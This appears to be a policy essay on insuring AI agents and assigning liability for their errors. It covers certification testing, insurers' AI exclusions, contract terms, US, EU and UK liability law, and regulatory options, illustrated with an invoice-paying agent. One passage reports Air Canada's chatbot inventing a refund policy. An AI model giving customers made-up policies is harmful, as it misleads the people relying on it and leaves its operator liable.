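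Even if an agent passed 5,000 independent tests without an error, that would only support the claim that it fails at most once in about 1,670 similar situations. ElevenLabs' customers run over three million agents, so many failures could still occur under such a certificate. The certificate is more useful as evidence that the developer has dealt with known weaknesses. AIUC also accredits the standard's auditors itself, and an outside body would have less reason to approve a lenient auditor.

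Trout and colleagues reply that insurers have better incentives than ordinary auditors because they pay when they misjudge a customer. The argument is strong when the firm that judges the risk also keeps most of it, but weaker when that firm collects a fee and passes the risk on. Insurance Business' *AI exclusions are spreading* (2026) reports that a start-up called Harbor wants to go further: it would monitor a company's agents, block bad actions before they happen and cover the remaining risk with its own money.

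Trout and colleagues offer two pieces of evidence on whether an insurer's supervision prevents losses. The first is that the best quarter of large American cyber insurers pay out a much smaller share of their premiums than the average insurer does. But they ranked the insurers by that share, so some gap would appear even if all were equally skilled and some were lucky. The second is a German survey in which cyber losses grew by about 70% over four years among insured businesses and by 250% across the economy. The survey is more encouraging, though firms that buy insurance may be more careful to begin with.

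### Exclusions

Most insured AI risk is still covered by policies that don't mention AI. Insurers call this "silent" cover, and Trout and colleagues estimate that it accounted for over 90% of insurers' exposure to agents in March 2026. The insurers never priced this risk, and many are now excluding it from coverage.

Lyons (2026), in *Arising Out of AI?*, compares the change with the insurance industry's response to hacking about 20 years ago. Insurers found that their ordinary policies were covering data breaches, a risk they had never considered, so they excluded those losses and sold separate cyber policies. AI worries them partly because it can repeat one error quickly. In Lyons's example, a badly adjusted vision system on a production line passes an entire defective batch, which leads to thousands of claims.

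The Insurance Services Office, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, published a set of AI exclusions in July 2025. The broadest, CG 40 47, excludes injury, property damage and advertising claims "arising out of" generative AI from general liability policies. Rosanes (2026), in *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy*, reports that Trades Coverage, an insurance marketplace, had found 4,078 records of such exclusions by the end of July 2026, of which 2,369 were in force. Insurers moved quickly, since there were no such records in mid-2025, but these are state-level filings and don't show how many customers have lost cover.

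The exclusions depend very little on how autonomous a system is. The standard definition covers any trained system that can create content or responses, so it applies equally to a chatbot and to an agent with a bank account. Rosanes describes a contractor who uses AI for a single estimate and does the rest of the job conventionally. A later claim could still fall under the exclusion, even if someone had checked the estimate. If a firm loses its cover with or without a person in charge, its insurer gives it no reward for keeping one.

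Some in the industry object to wording this broad. John Doyle, chief executive of the insurance broker Marsh, said it could create "real confusion and uncertainty" (Saini, 2026, *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*). Brokers have a financial interest in selling cover, but the complaint seems fair when a policy treats one AI-written estimate like a whole job done by an agent. Law360's *UK Carriers Tackle 'Silent AI' In Policy Updates* reports that some insurers in Britain are instead writing AI cover into their main commercial policies.

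The invoice company would lose less from CG 40 47 than a builder would. A payment to a thief injures nobody and damages no property, so general liability insurance would be unlikely to cover it anyway. Jones Day (2026), a law firm, lists cyber, technology errors-and-omissions and directors' policies among those that may still cover various AI losses. Whether one of them covers an agent's wrong payment depends on the policy's wording, which the company should check before it removes the clerk.

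CSIS's *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* argues that companies will hold back from AI they can't insure. That would be a loss where the AI is safe, but it could be useful where a company deployed an agent only because an insurer had unknowingly been covering its mistakes.

### Contracts and liability

Xu and colleagues note that AI providers often disclaim consequential damages, the losses that follow from a failure, such as money sent to the wrong account. Under such a contract, the invoice company might recover part of its subscription fee but not the $2,000. Some providers promise to indemnify customers of generative AI, but a promise that covers copyright claims, for example, would not cover a wrong payment.

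A warranty would be worth much more, because it could save the company up to $180,000 a year if the provider guaranteed no more than one error per 10,000 payments and covered any losses above that. The provider is also better placed to pay for the tests. If 100 customers have similar invoices, the $150,000 test costs $1,500 per customer, and even quite small firms would do better to use an agent proven to work autonomously than to require approval. Each customer would still need some tests of its own, and the provider would have to trust customers not to connect the agent to unsuitable systems.

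When a contract doesn't settle who pays, the company that deployed the agent is usually liable first. Trout and colleagues cite Air Canada, whose chatbot invented a refund policy. A Canadian tribunal held the airline responsible and made it compensate the customer. Similarly, if the invoice company's agent pays a thief, the company normally still owes the supplier, although an American court may shift some of the loss to a supplier whose careless security let the thief in.

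#### United States

American liability for an agent's mistakes comes mostly from state law. Nearly every state has adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which lets an automated system bind its user to a contract that no person reviewed. Someone without a contract usually has to prove that the company was negligent, meaning it failed to take reasonable care. Makers of defective products can be liable without negligence, but courts have disagreed about when software is a product, and these claims generally don't cover purely financial losses.

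#### European Union

The EU's Product Liability Directive of 2024 counts software, including AI, as a product and makes the manufacturer liable for harm caused by a defect, even without proof of fault. It applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. People can claim for death, injury, and damage to private property or data, but a business can't use the directive to recover a misdirected payment. The European Commission also proposed an AI Liability Directive to make fault easier to prove, but withdrew it in 2025. Claims for financial loss therefore depend mainly on contracts and each country's own law.

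#### United Kingdom

Britain's Consumer Protection Act 1987 also makes producers liable for defective products without proof of fault, but it is unclear how far it covers software sold on its own. For business losses, people again rely mostly on contracts and negligence. For self-driving cars, the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018 requires the insurer to pay the victim of a crash that an insured car caused while driving itself. The insurer can then recover the money from whoever was responsible.

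A supplier with a contract therefore has a fairly good claim against the invoice company in all three places, while a stranger with a purely financial loss has a much weaker one. For example, if a supplier can't pay its staff because its money went to a thief, the staff are unlikely to recover anything from the invoice company. The company can leave this part of the residual loss out of its calculation.

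### Rules that would change the price

Governments could change what a company pays in several ways.

| Rule | What changes for the company | Main objection |
|---|---|---|
| Strict liability | It pays for harm even if it was careful | Small firms can't pay large claims |
| Compulsory insurance | It pays a premium before anything goes wrong | Insurers have little loss data |
| Authority widened in stages | Its early mistakes are smaller | One faulty model can hit many customers at once |
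| Required audits | It can't skip the tests | Fixed costs favour large firms |

#### Strict liability

If the invoice company had to pay for every loss its agent caused, deploying a proven autonomous agent would become cheaper than deploying an unproven one. A regulator wouldn't have to know how many tests were enough, because the company would weigh the price of testing against the full damage. A negligence rule works less well because the company can avoid paying by showing that it took ordinary care, and nobody has yet settled what ordinary care means for an AI agent.

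The threat of liability is weak against a firm that can't pay. A company with $500,000 in assets can lose at most $500,000, so it bears only a tenth of a $5 million loss and will tend to spend too little on preventing it. Making the AI developer liable would add a party that has more money and can fix a fault for every customer at once. But the developer doesn't choose the customer's payment limit, and full liability could make it pay for a customer's recklessness.

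Liability can also discourage learning. Trout and colleagues describe evidence from cyber insurance that firms suppress investigation findings to avoid creating proof of their negligence. Strict liability reduces that motive because claimants do not have to prove negligence, but a firm may still want to hide that its agent caused the harm. Trout and colleagues favour clearer liability laws but oppose blanket immunity for certified firms. Such immunity would give firms little reason to do more than pass the audit.

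#### Compulsory insurance

Compulsory insurance deals with the firm that can't pay, because the money is available before the accident. The best precedent may be insurance for injured workers, which American states made compulsory in the early twentieth century. Trout and colleagues report that injury rates fell by half between 1926 and 1945 and give insurers' inspectors some of the credit. Machinery and working practices also improved in those years, so insurance can't account for the whole fall.

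Insurers of factory accidents could count injuries, and robotaxi insurers can now count claims, but insurers of AI agents have much less to count. *Deepfakes and copyright suits are writing AI's first loss history* (Sellers, 2026) describes a study of 713 incidents and 249 lawsuits in which firms that merely deploy AI barely appear. These firms may have few losses, or they may absorb them quietly, as a company might after paying an invoice twice. The data also go out of date quickly. Trout and colleagues argue that standard actuarial models will always lag behind, because the length of the tasks that agents can complete doubles roughly every four months.

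If insurers can't tell customers apart, they may charge everyone the same, so careful customers pay for careless ones. Xu and colleagues tested this on 25,000 simulated agent tasks. A flat price made low-risk customers overpay by $17,000 to $20,000 per task, while some financial customers got a subsidy of up to $55,000. Prices based on the customer, the task and the agent's recorded actions cut the average error from $17,700 to $569. A big improvement was likely because the rules that generated the simulated losses used much the same information as those prices. The study is therefore better evidence that flat prices can be badly unfair than that an insurer could achieve an error of $569 in practice.

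Trout and colleagues propose using test results until claims data accumulate. This should work for common errors, like the invoice agent's. It works much less well for the rare disasters insurers fear most, because detecting them would take far too many tests.

Insurance is also harder to provide when many customers use the same model. Three providers supply over 80% of the models that businesses use, according to Trout and colleagues. Suppose an insurer has 1,000 customers, each with ordinary losses of $20,000 a year, and there is a 1% chance each year that a faulty model costs every customer $1 million. The expected loss is about $30,000 per customer, so an insurer charging that amount would collect $30 million a year but could face a bill of $1 billion. With ten times as many customers, both the premiums and the bill would be ten times larger. Xu and colleagues prove that adding customers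 averages out separate failures but not shared ones.

For now, Trout and colleagues advise insurers to exclude losses that originate in the underlying model. That protects the insurer but leaves the customer without cover for the failures it can do least to prevent. The exclusion may also be hard to enforce, since someone has to work out whether the model or the customer's own software caused the mistake. If a compulsory policy had this exclusion, the victims of the largest failures could get nothing.

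The alternatives are to spread the loss more widely or to have the government cover part of it. AI developers could insure one another through a mutual company, or sell bonds whose buyers lose money if a catastrophe occurs. Trout and colleagues think that private insurers could survive catastrophes costing up to the low tens of billions of dollars, and that governments would have to cover most of the cost of anything larger. A government guarantee can make developers less careful, but they may already expect the government to rescue them. If so, it would be better to make the guarantee explicit and attach a fee and safety conditions.

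#### Authority widened in stages

A regulator, an insurer or the company's own bank could limit the agent to small payments at first and raise the limit as its record grew. At 100,000 payments a year, the agent would reach 3,000 payments in 11 days and 30,000 in under four months. If somebody checked every payment and found no errors, these records would support the same claims as the tests. At 10,000 payments a year, reaching 30,000 would take three years. If the company changed models every three months, the record would restart each time and never reach 30,000, even at the higher volume.

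Each limit also covers only one customer. If 10,000 companies each cap their agents at $10,000 a day and all use the same faulty model, together they could lose $100 million in a day without any of them exceeding its limit. Providers could reduce this risk by releasing a new version to a small share of customers first. That would delay improvements for everyone else, including security fixes, so providers may need a faster way to release urgent ones.

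#### Required audits

An audit can expose a problem before anyone gets hurt, and it doesn't depend on a victim's ability to sue. An audit requirement is also the rule that burdens small firms most. At $300,000, the lowest estimate for an outside audit of a leading AI developer, an audit would cost 3 cents per payment for a firm making ten million payments, $3 for one making 100,000, and $30 for one making 10,000. If every company that used an invoice agent had to buy such an audit, only the largest would use an agent, and the rest would go back to paying clerks.

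Regulators could require the expensive audit only of the developer and let customers rely on it, adding just a short local check of the agent's permissions and payment limits. They could also exempt agents whose worst mistake would do little harm, much as the American military standard requires less work when little is at stake. An exemption based on the size of the firm would be easier to administer but less sensible, because a small company can give an agent access to a very large account.

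Electrical safety offers a precedent for introducing such audits gradually. Insurers helped found Underwriters Laboratories in 1894 to test electrical equipment, and its standards were voluntary at first. Trout and colleagues describe how building codes later referred to these standards, once people knew from experience which ones worked. But an appliance changes little after it leaves the factory, and Trout and colleagues acknowledge that standards for AI agents will have to change far faster. They suggest repeating the technical tests every quarter and the full audit every year. These repeats could cost a small firm more than the first certificate.
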